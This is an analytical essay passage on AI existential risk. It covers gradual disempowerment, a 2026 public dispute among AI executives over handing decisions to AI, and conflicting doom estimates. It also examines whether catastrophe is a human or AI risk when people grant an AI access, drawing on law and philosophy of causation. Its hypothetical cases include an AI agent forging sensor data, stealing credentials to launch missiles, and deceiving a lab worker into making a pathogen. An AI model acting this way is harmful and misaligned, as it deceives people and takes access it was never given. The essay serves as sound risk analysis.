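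### Handing over control gradually

People might also give up control without a struggle. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines how people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government through many small improvements in AI, with no sudden takeover.

Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI did most of the work, a government could get its revenue from AI companies and enforce its laws with machines. Citizens could still vote, but a government that ignored them would have less to fear. Each decision to replace people with AI might look sensible, since a company that kept slower, more expensive human managers could lose business to one that didn't.

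Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Let Y be the size of the economy and *s* the share of its income that goes to people. Human income is then

H = s × Y

If the economy doubled every five years while the human share of it halved every ten, people's income would still double every ten years, even as they lost power relative to machines. If their share fell faster than the economy grew, they would get poorer and might eventually be unable to afford food. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes this second path, in which widespread use of AI leads to mass unemployment and leaves people unable to meet their basic needs. Even a rising income might not be enough if machines bid up the price of land and energy, as they do in Critch and Tsimerman's story about solar panels replacing farms.

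Kulveit and colleagues think that absolute disempowerment could plausibly lead to human extinction, but it wouldn't necessarily do so. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 25 million around 1920 to about 3 million by 1960, as engines took over their work. They didn't die out, because people liked riding them. Elon Musk expects humans to become "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives. Labradors have no say in how people run the world, but most are well fed. People in that position would be alive, but their permanent loss of influence would still be an existential catastrophe. Their survival would depend on the machines' continued goodwill, or on laws and property rights that the machines had some reason to respect.

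In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a less orderly decline. She contrasts decisive risks, in which a single event such as a takeover ruins humanity, with accumulative ones, in which smaller harms weaken society until a shock brings it down. In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have destroyed public trust, and AI-driven surveillance is everywhere. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

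Kulveit and colleagues describe a world where institutions may work better than ever but no longer for people, while Kasirzadeh describes one where they stop working. She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, and replies that today's world is so interconnected that a failure in one region can quickly spread to all the others, as Covid-19 did. This is a good reason to expect a worldwide collapse, but not to expect that everyone would die. The people who depended least on the rest of the world would be the most likely to survive. Her argument doesn't require extinction, though, because her definition of existential risk includes unrecoverable collapse.

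Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that both accounts include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that would slow it down, such as resistance. People who expect to lose their jobs and influence may strike, vote for bans or fight, possibly long before AI can replace them.

There is already some evidence of such resistance. In a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey, 57% of Americans opposed having a data centre built in their community, though many may have been thinking of their electricity bills, since 77% worried about those. Resistance makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely, but Jedlička doesn't claim it makes the future safe. A violent conflict over AI could itself be a disaster, and a government that feared its own citizens might turn to AI sooner.

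### The argument among AI companies

In November 2026, the heads of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should hand over decisions to superintelligent AI. On 25 November, Madison Mills reported in Axios (*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, 2026) that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to such systems. Supporters of this view compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once the cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers.

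Mills also listed past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said that where lives or safety are at stake, people will "really want" AI to take over the decision. The same month, he argued that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. But he also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

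Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that expecting a handover was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, and that not all of them welcomed it.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing government to AI "a terrible idea" and distinguished it from letting AI finish a particular task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He said he had mixed views on such automation, and that companies might need to limit how independently AI builds the next generation of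 AI. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control, and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, agreed with him about the slogans. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Axios stood by its report.

Castro suggests that the executives may disagree less than their language implies. Earlier in the month, Altman had called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea", the same words Amodei used. Amodei pointed out that all the companies are building products that automate increasingly complex work.

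His distinction between governing and completing a task is sensible for a car but harder to apply to a government, because much of governing consists of tasks. Officials assess benefit claims, draft budgets, decide whom to inspect and summarise options for ministers. An AI could take over each of these from beginning to end without anyone deciding that it should govern. The executives have all rejected an open transfer of power, but Kulveit and colleagues worry about one that nobody announces.

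Altman described that possibility at a Federal Reserve event in July 2025, as reported by The Washington Times (2025). He imagined people relying on AI systems they couldn't understand, so that "even without a drop of malevolence from anyone", society might veer off in a strange direction. He had said people were working to prevent misuse and a rogue AI, but he offered no such reassurance about this.

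### What the probability estimates refer to

Public estimates of the danger range from almost zero to near certainty, and they don't all refer to the same thing.

| Who | Estimate | Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leadership | Above 90% | Human extinction | Governments make no aggressive response soon |
| Dario Amodei | 10% to 25% | A catastrophic outcome, not necessarily extinction | None stated |
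| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 20% | "Doom", undefined | None stated |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom", undefined | None stated |

Axios collected the last three in September 2026 without dating them individually. The first is from MIRI, which believes that extinction is the default outcome unless governments halt the development of superintelligence. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sounds even more certain, but the book's *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* explains that the title is meant as a warning, not a claim of complete certainty. It compares the title to telling a friend who is about to drink poison that it will kill them.

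Estimates that look very different can be compatible. Someone who accepted MIRI's 90%, but thought there was only a 22% chance that companies would build superintelligence without a strong government response, would put the chance of extinction by that route at about 20%, the top of Hinton's range.

Two people can also give the same estimate for doom but disagree widely about extinction. Suppose both put the chance of doom at 20% and count loss of control as doom. If one thinks extinction would always follow and the other thinks it would follow one time in 20, their estimates for extinction are 20% and 1%. The Observatory and RAND differ on the same question of how likely extinction is after a loss of control.

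Nobody can check these forecasts the way weather forecasters check theirs, by making thousands of predictions and seeing what happens. Human extinction has never happened, and if it did, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts. If everyone is still alive in 2036, that will be consistent with a forecast of either 1% or 20%, and only weak evidence for the first over the second. The experts also read one another's arguments, so several similar numbers may amount to little more than one opinion.

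## Does human-granted access make it a human risk or an AI risk?

Suppose a government puts an AI system in charge of its missiles, and the system mistakes a false alarm for an attack and starts a war that eventually kills everyone. Two people could agree on every step of these events and still disagree about whether to call them a human failure or an AI catastrophe.

On the human-risk view, whoever connected the system caused the disaster. Software can't hurt anyone without access to the outside world, however intelligent it is, so the officials who gave it control of the missiles made it dangerous. They knew what missiles do and could have refused. Blaming the AI would give them an excuse and encourage others to take the same risk. The Sociable took roughly this view of the RAND study, saying that much of what an AI would need would come from "direct human intervention, naivete, and/or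 stupidity".

On the AI-risk view, every cause needs background conditions, and access is one of them. A burglar who enters through an unlocked door has still committed burglary. If the officials had given the same permissions to a more reliable system, nobody would have died, so something about this AI made the difference. Calling the war a human failure might also suggest that more careful officials would solve the problem, when these officials may have been careful and still not have understood the system.

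### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Judges in English-speaking countries usually start with the but-for test, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. They ask whether the harm would have happened but for what the defendant did. An AI with no connection to the missiles could not have started the war, so the officials' decision to connect it was necessary. An AI that recognised the false alarm would not have fired, so the AI's mistake was necessary too, and neither the decision nor the mistake was sufficient alone.

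When investigators say that a short circuit burned down a house, they mean that it was enough to do so when combined with other conditions, such as flammable material nearby and the absence of a sprinkler. They don't mean that short circuits always start fires, or that the house could not have burned down in some other way. The philosopher J. L. Mackie called such a cause an INUS condition, an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition, and he thought that causes typically have this form.

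His idea also fits a nuclear catastrophe. Let H mean that missiles exist and are ready to fire, and let A mean that an AI system behaves dangerously once it can reach them. The AI might get access because people grant it (G) or because it breaks in (B). People might also start a nuclear war without any AI (W). The catastrophe then happens if

(G and A and H) or (B and A and H) or (W and H)

Each bracket lists conditions that are together enough to cause the catastrophe, leaving out obvious ones such as working rockets. If people grant the access, G, A and H are all INUS conditions. The AI is therefore a cause of the catastrophe, as are the officials and the people who built the missiles.

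Some philosophers think that causation itself doesn't make some causes more important than others. Bebb and Beebee, in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, describe an "egalitarian" concept on which everything an effect depends on is equally a cause. When someone sends an email, for example, the flow of electricity to the laptop is as much a cause as the click on the button. This concept supports the AI-risk view against the claim that the AI did nothing, but it doesn't support the claim that the AI was the *real* cause and the officials merely provided an opportunity.

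The 2005 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* also discusses cases where the but-for test can give strange results. In one, two hunters independently shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. He would have died even if only one of them had fired, so the test seems to clear them both. Many legal theorists instead ask whether an act was a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Both hunters' shots meet that test.

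In the other example, someone gives a man a lethal dose of poison, but before it can work, he receives a fatal wound. Lawyers treat the wound as the cause of death, even though he would have died anyway. Both sides of the argument about AI could make a similar excuse. Officials might say that the AI would have broken into the missile network if they had not let it in. The AI's makers might say that a tired officer would have believed the same false alarm. Neither excuse works, because the cause depends on how the war actually started, even if it might have started another way.

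### When a later act breaks the chain

Lawyers can't treat every INUS condition as grounds for liability, because some are ordinary background conditions. The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed the best-known way to narrow the list. According to Oxford Royale's *Causation and Responsibility in Criminal Law*, they counted a dropped match as the cause of a fire because it was abnormal, and oxygen as only a condition because it is always there. They also held that another person's later act breaks the chain of causation only if it is a "free, voluntary and informed act".

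This is why the burglar is a convenient example for the AI-risk view. He freely chose to steal and knew what he was doing, so his act breaks the causal chain from the unlocked door to the missing television. The example leaves open whether an AI's act could break the chain in the same way.

Under present law, an AI's act could not break the chain of causation between the harm and the people who gave the AI access. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person whose later act breaks the chain must make a significant difference to the harm, act independently of any motive that the defendant supplied, and usually intend the harm or at least be reckless about it. An AI agent might meet these conditions. But the person must also be a responsible agent, which excludes young children and people who are insane, and no court treats an AI system as a responsible agent. According to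 the 2005 version of the entry, only human beings and organisations such as companies and states can bear legal responsibility.

In law, an AI is more like a dangerous dog than a burglar. When a dog bites a visitor, the dog causes the injury, but its owner must pay because the owner bears the risk of what the dog might do. The AI-risk view can therefore be right about causation while the human-risk view is right about responsibility. The two conflict only if we assume that whatever causes a harm must also be blamed for it.

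The owner might still escape liability if the harm was unusual enough. Courts generally excuse a defendant when an extraordinary natural event or an extreme coincidence intervenes, and a company might argue that its agent's behaviour was just as unforeseeable. That argument became harder to make in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers.

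If courts one day accepted advanced AI systems as responsible agents, an AI's deliberate act could break the chain of causation. The officials who gave it the missiles might then have a defence they lack today, which might surprise supporters of the AI-risk view.

### Naming the unusual factor

People outside courtrooms also pick out one cause from many, and they tend to choose whatever broke a rule. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) discusses an experiment about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write a message. Participants mostly said that the professor had caused the problem, although the assistant had done the same thing.

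Hitchcock and Knobe explain this by saying that, when asked what caused an outcome, people imagine how things could have gone differently, and they find it more natural to imagine someone obeying a rule than breaking one. The rule can be a moral one or simply what usually happens.

If this is right, people might change their minds about who caused an AI disaster without learning anything new about it. The United States, Britain, France and China have all promised to keep the use of nuclear weapons under human control, so today people would probably blame any of these governments that gave an AI the power to launch missiles. If every nuclear state did the same for thirty years without an accident, this would seem normal, and after a disaster people might instead blame the AI's unusual behaviour, even though the officials who gave it that power would have contributed just as much.

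Timing affects these judgements too. When two people in a chain of events do the same thing, participants in experiments tend to name the later one as the cause. This tendency almost disappears if the earlier person broke a rule and the later one did not. An AI system always acts after the people who connect it, so people may blame the AI whenever connecting it seemed acceptable.

Henne, Bello and colleagues found, in *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, that people also tend to pick rule-breakers as causes when they judge what *will* cause an outcome. This matters here because every argument about AI and extinction concerns the future. Someone who sees connecting AI to everything as normal progress may find it hard to see those connections as a cause of danger.

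### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is fairly to blame. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control its behaviour. When a machine learns from experience, its makers and owner may be unable to do either, and the machine itself isn't a suitable object of blame.

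The gap is real for some of the people involved. A programmer who improved a training method ten years before the disaster could not have known what an AI would eventually do with a missile. The gap is much narrower for the officials, who knew, or should have known, that they could not predict what the AI would do. Connecting an unpredictable system to nuclear weapons is blameworthy whatever the system later does.

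The law can also make someone liable for harm when nobody is to blame. It often makes employers pay for harm that their employees do at work, even if the employers did nothing wrong. Legislators could make the owners of AI agents liable in the same way. This would give victims somebody to sue, but it would not answer Matthias' moral question, since an owner can owe compensation without deserving blame.

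### Five cases

The following cases differ mainly in how the AI gets its access. Each assumes that everyone eventually dies, although this is unlikely in the missile cases.

- **Delegated launch authority.** A government lets an AI system launch missiles without asking anyone, and a false alarm sets it off.
- **A deceived officer.** An AI agent with no role in the armed forces sends forged sensor data to a warning officer. The officer believes it, and the country's leader orders a launch.
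- **Stolen credentials.** An AI agent steals passwords and codes, gets into a missile network and launches without anyone's help.
- **A hired helper.** An AI agent pays a laboratory worker to do what looks like ordinary vaccine research. The work produces a new pathogen that the agent designed.
- **Default permissions.** A company installs an AI agent to manage its orders. Nobody changes the default settings, which also give the agent control of an automated laboratory, and it makes a new pathogen there.

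As before, "yes" means that the AI caused the extinction by itself on that reading.

| Case | No human intends it | No human grants the decisive access | No human helps | No human-made weapon or hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated launch authority | Yes | No | No | No |
| A deceived officer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Stolen credentials | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A hired helper | Yes | Yes, if hiding the purpose counts as deception | No | Yes |
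| Default permissions | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The view that human-granted access makes this a human risk is most convincing when officials have delegated launch authority to an AI. The officials acted freely, they knew the weapons could kill millions, and no other person's decision came between theirs and the launch. The view is least convincing when an AI agent gets access with stolen credentials. Somebody must have given the agent a computer and a network connection, but the owners of millions of harmless programs give them the same things.

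The deceived officer and the leader who orders the launch both act after the AI does, but neither breaks the chain of causation, because an act based on forged data is not an informed one. If the armed forces had installed the same AI to analyse warnings, they would have granted it the decisive access, and the "yes" under that heading in the table would become a "no", even though the officer would still see the same false data and pass on the same false warning.

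The hired helper is innocent for the same reason as the officer. According to the 2005 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, we would naturally say that someone who deceives another person has caused that person to act. But if the helper, a laboratory worker, began to suspect the truth and carried on for the money, a court might find the helper reckless, which is sometimes enough to break the chain of causation. How much of the disaster we attribute to the AI would then depend on what the helper suspected.

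Default permissions are the hardest case, because nobody decided to give the agent access to the laboratory. Courts usually don't hold people liable for failing to prevent harm, but they make an exception for those who created the danger, as the company did when it installed the agent. Courts also often treat removing a safeguard as a cause of the harm that follows, as when somebody stops a lifeguard from rescuing a swimmer. An employee who deliberately switched off a block on the agent's access to the laboratory would therefore be easier to hold liable than a company that never set up a block.

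Ordinary judgements about omissions raise a similar difficulty. If a man promises to water his neighbour's plant and forgets, people say he caused its death, although nobody else watered it either. They single him out because he was supposed to water it. If checking the agent's settings was nobody's job, people may be unable to name anyone who failed to do it, and may therefore blame the AI.

### How researchers classify such risks

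Researchers who classify AI risks have to decide where such cases belong. One common scheme has three categories: AI-driven risks, which come from a system's own behaviour; AI-enabled risks, in which people use AI to do harm; and sociotechnical risks, which arise from how institutions and AI systems work together.

Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* defines misuse as cases where "human decision-making is the main cause of catastrophe", and accidents as cases where an AI works against its operators' decisions. This definition of misuse is wider than the usual one, in which somebody intends the harm. It includes wars that nobody wants but that start because automated systems miscalculate.

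The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks that researchers have described, classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. An outcome counts as intentional if it was an expected result of pursuing a goal, whether the goal was a person's or an AI's. The first edition, published in 2024, attributed 51% of the risks to AI and 34% to humans, with the rest unclear or due to something else.

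The table applies these definitions to the five cases, which neither Martin nor the MIT editors classified. All five would occur after people had put the system into use.

| Case | Common division | Martin | MIT repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated launch authority | Sociotechnical | Misuse | AI or human, unintentional |
| A deceived officer | AI-driven | Accident | AI, intentional |
| Stolen credentials | AI-driven | Accident | AI, intentional |
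| A hired helper | AI-driven | Accident | AI, intentional |
| Default permissions | AI-driven or sociotechnical | Accident | AI, intentional, or human, unintentional |

None of the cases is AI-enabled, because nobody in them wants to do harm. If a terrorist group had ordered the agent to steal the credentials, that case would be AI-enabled and Martin would probably call it misuse, even if the agent took the same steps.

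Delegated launch authority is the hardest case to classify. Martin would call it misuse, but someone who reserves that word for intended harm would not. The MIT editors could attribute it to the AI's mistake or the government's decision, depending on how the original source described it. We should therefore be careful with any claim that most AI risk comes from misuse, or from AI itself. The 51% in the repository measures how researchers describe risks, not how likely those risks are.

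Experts also doubt that the lists are complete. Martin based his categories on a 2019 survey that asked researchers to assign probabilities to five scenarios and to "other". The median answer for "other" was 20%, and the researchers rated their confidence in their estimates at 2 out of 7.

Sienicki and Sienicki avoid some of these problems by classifying how a catastrophe starts. They name autonomous misalignment, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment, and accept that these can interact. A company might rush an agent into service to keep up with a rival, neglect its settings, and discover too late that it was misaligned. Calling this only an AI risk or only a human risk would leave out some of the causes, and each cause would need a different safeguard.

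### What podcast guests disagree about

Koçak and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that agreeing on what "by itself" means would not resolve many disputes about AI and extinction, which suggests that these disputes are not mainly about words.

Researchers collected what guests said about the risks of AI on 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between 2018 and 2026. Two language models independently broke each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. A third model compared the two versions and produced the final one. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the arguments, found nothing invented, and had no reservations about 196 of them.

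The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The models compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different guest, which made 9,182 pairs. In 7,526 of these, or 82%, the two conclusions were incompatible. The models then looked for the root disagreements, the ones that would remain even if the two guests settled their other differences.

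| Kind of premise | Average share of premises | Average share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | 5.5% | 4.0% |

Guests disagreed disproportionately often about causal claims and forecasts, which make up about two thirds of the root disagreements but less than 40% of the premises. Definitions account for only one root disagreement in 25.

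One pair is Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is exaggerated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. Even if they agreed on what "by itself" means, they would still disagree on the underlying questions: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could stop dangerous ones, and whether people can rely on finding countermeasures when the first failure might leave no chance to recover.

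Some guests did argue about whether people or AI would be to blame. Eight argued that AI systems are tools without a will of their own, so the danger comes from people who misuse them. The pessimistic arguments on this theme mostly didn't deny that people would misuse AI. Seven guests, for instance, feared that a few companies or governments would use it to control everyone else. Koçak and colleagues conclude that the two sides partly share a concern about human misuse but disagree about whether it replaces the danger from autonomous AI or adds to it. Arguments on this theme make up 28 of the 216 they sorted by subject, about 13%.

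The 4% may understate how much definitions matter. The models looked for root disagreements only in pairs of conclusions that contradicted each other. In the other 18%, the guests may have been talking past one another, as we would expect if they meant different things by the same words. Guests also left about 40% of their definitions unstated, so the models had to infer them. In this study, a causal claim is a claim about how one thing leads to another, such as "better AI will be easier to control", and not necessarily about who deserves to be called the cause.

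Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts either. But Koçak and colleagues point to an earlier project in which people with opposing views on AI risk worked together for months. Those participants also disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes, and they still disagreed at the end.

### Liability

Calling it a human risk or an AI risk has only a limited effect on who is liable, because courts don't have to choose a single cause. When several people's acts combine to cause a harm, each can be fully liable for it. For example, the government that bought an AI system and the company that sold it could both be fully liable for the same launch.

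Extinction creates a more basic problem, since nobody would be left to sue or punish. Even a disaster that killed a hundred million people would cost far more than any company could pay. The threat of a lawsuit may therefore do little to discourage a gamble that could kill everyone. Liability can help only before such a disaster, by making companies pay for smaller accidents, which gives them a reason to fix faults that might later cause a large one.

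Lawmakers can also forbid a dangerous act before it hurts anyone. Many countries punish unlawful possession of a firearm even if the owner never fires it. A law could similarly make it a crime to give an AI system launch authority, or to connect one to a laboratory without an independent safety check. Because such a law would apply specifically to granted access, legislators would have to define that term carefully, as the case of default permissions shows.

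Some legal theorists would hold liable whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply, rather than search for its true cause. This works well for default permissions, because a software company can change a default once, whereas thousands of customers would each have to notice the problem and correct it. It works less well for stolen credentials, where the AI's developer, the network's owner and the person with the weak password could all have taken precautions, and nobody may know whose would have been cheapest.

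### Access, capability and hazards

The label may also influence what governments try to restrict. People who see a human risk will want rules about access, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command, while those who see an AI risk will want limits on what AI systems can do. RAND's researchers recommend a third approach, reducing the hazards themselves.

The earlier formula shows what each approach can achieve against a nuclear catastrophe:

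(G and A and H) or (B and A and H) or (W and H)

Rules about access prevent G, in which people hand over the missiles, but they don't stop an AI that breaks in. Limits on capability make break-ins less likely, and might also make an AI less dangerous once it has access. They would do little if a government gave its missiles to a mediocre system, because a less capable AI can still misread a false alarm. Reducing the number of missiles ready to fire weakens H, which appears in every bracket, including the one without AI.

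In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a strict limit on capability that would halt dangerous advances in AI while letting people keep using current, safe applications. They work at MIRI, which expects a superintelligence to kill everyone. The proposal makes sense on that assumption, because if no access rule could contain such a system, the only safe time to act would be before anyone built it.

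In Scientific American, Vermeer rejects shutting down AI development, arguing that it makes sense only if people don't care much about AI's benefits, and that they clearly do. This is a better argument against stopping all AI than against the MIRI proposal, which would keep the benefits people already have. It still has some force, since the proposed agreement would delay or prevent any benefits from more capable systems. How much that matters depends on how likely one thinks extinction is, not on how the risk is defined.

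Vermeer would instead reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the chemicals that could overheat the planet, and improve pandemic surveillance. He would also invest in AI safety research, because the same work helps prevent smaller and more certain harms. These measures would be worthwhile even if AI never threatened anyone, since people could start a nuclear war or release a pathogen without it.

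These measures would not all reduce the risk of extinction equally. RAND found that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so fewer warheads might save billions of lives while hardly changing the chance that everyone dies. Restrictions on powerful greenhouse gases should matter more, because RAND considered those gases a true extinction threat. Inspectors could also look for chemical plants without knowing whether a person or an AI was behind them. Pandemic surveillance would give isolated communities more warning, but it can't remove a pathogen that nobody has made yet. None of these measures would help against a means of killing that nobody has thought of.

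Controlling access may also get harder as robots spread. In a paper on robotics and advanced AI, RAND warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving as the bodies of AI-enabled adversaries. Someone who buys a robot to clean a warehouse lets its software control the machine, and the next update may put a very different AI in control. RAND found no straightforward regulation that would prevent dangerous combinations of abilities without holding back innovation, but it concluded that existing security practices for machines connected to computers could reduce the risk if people followed them.
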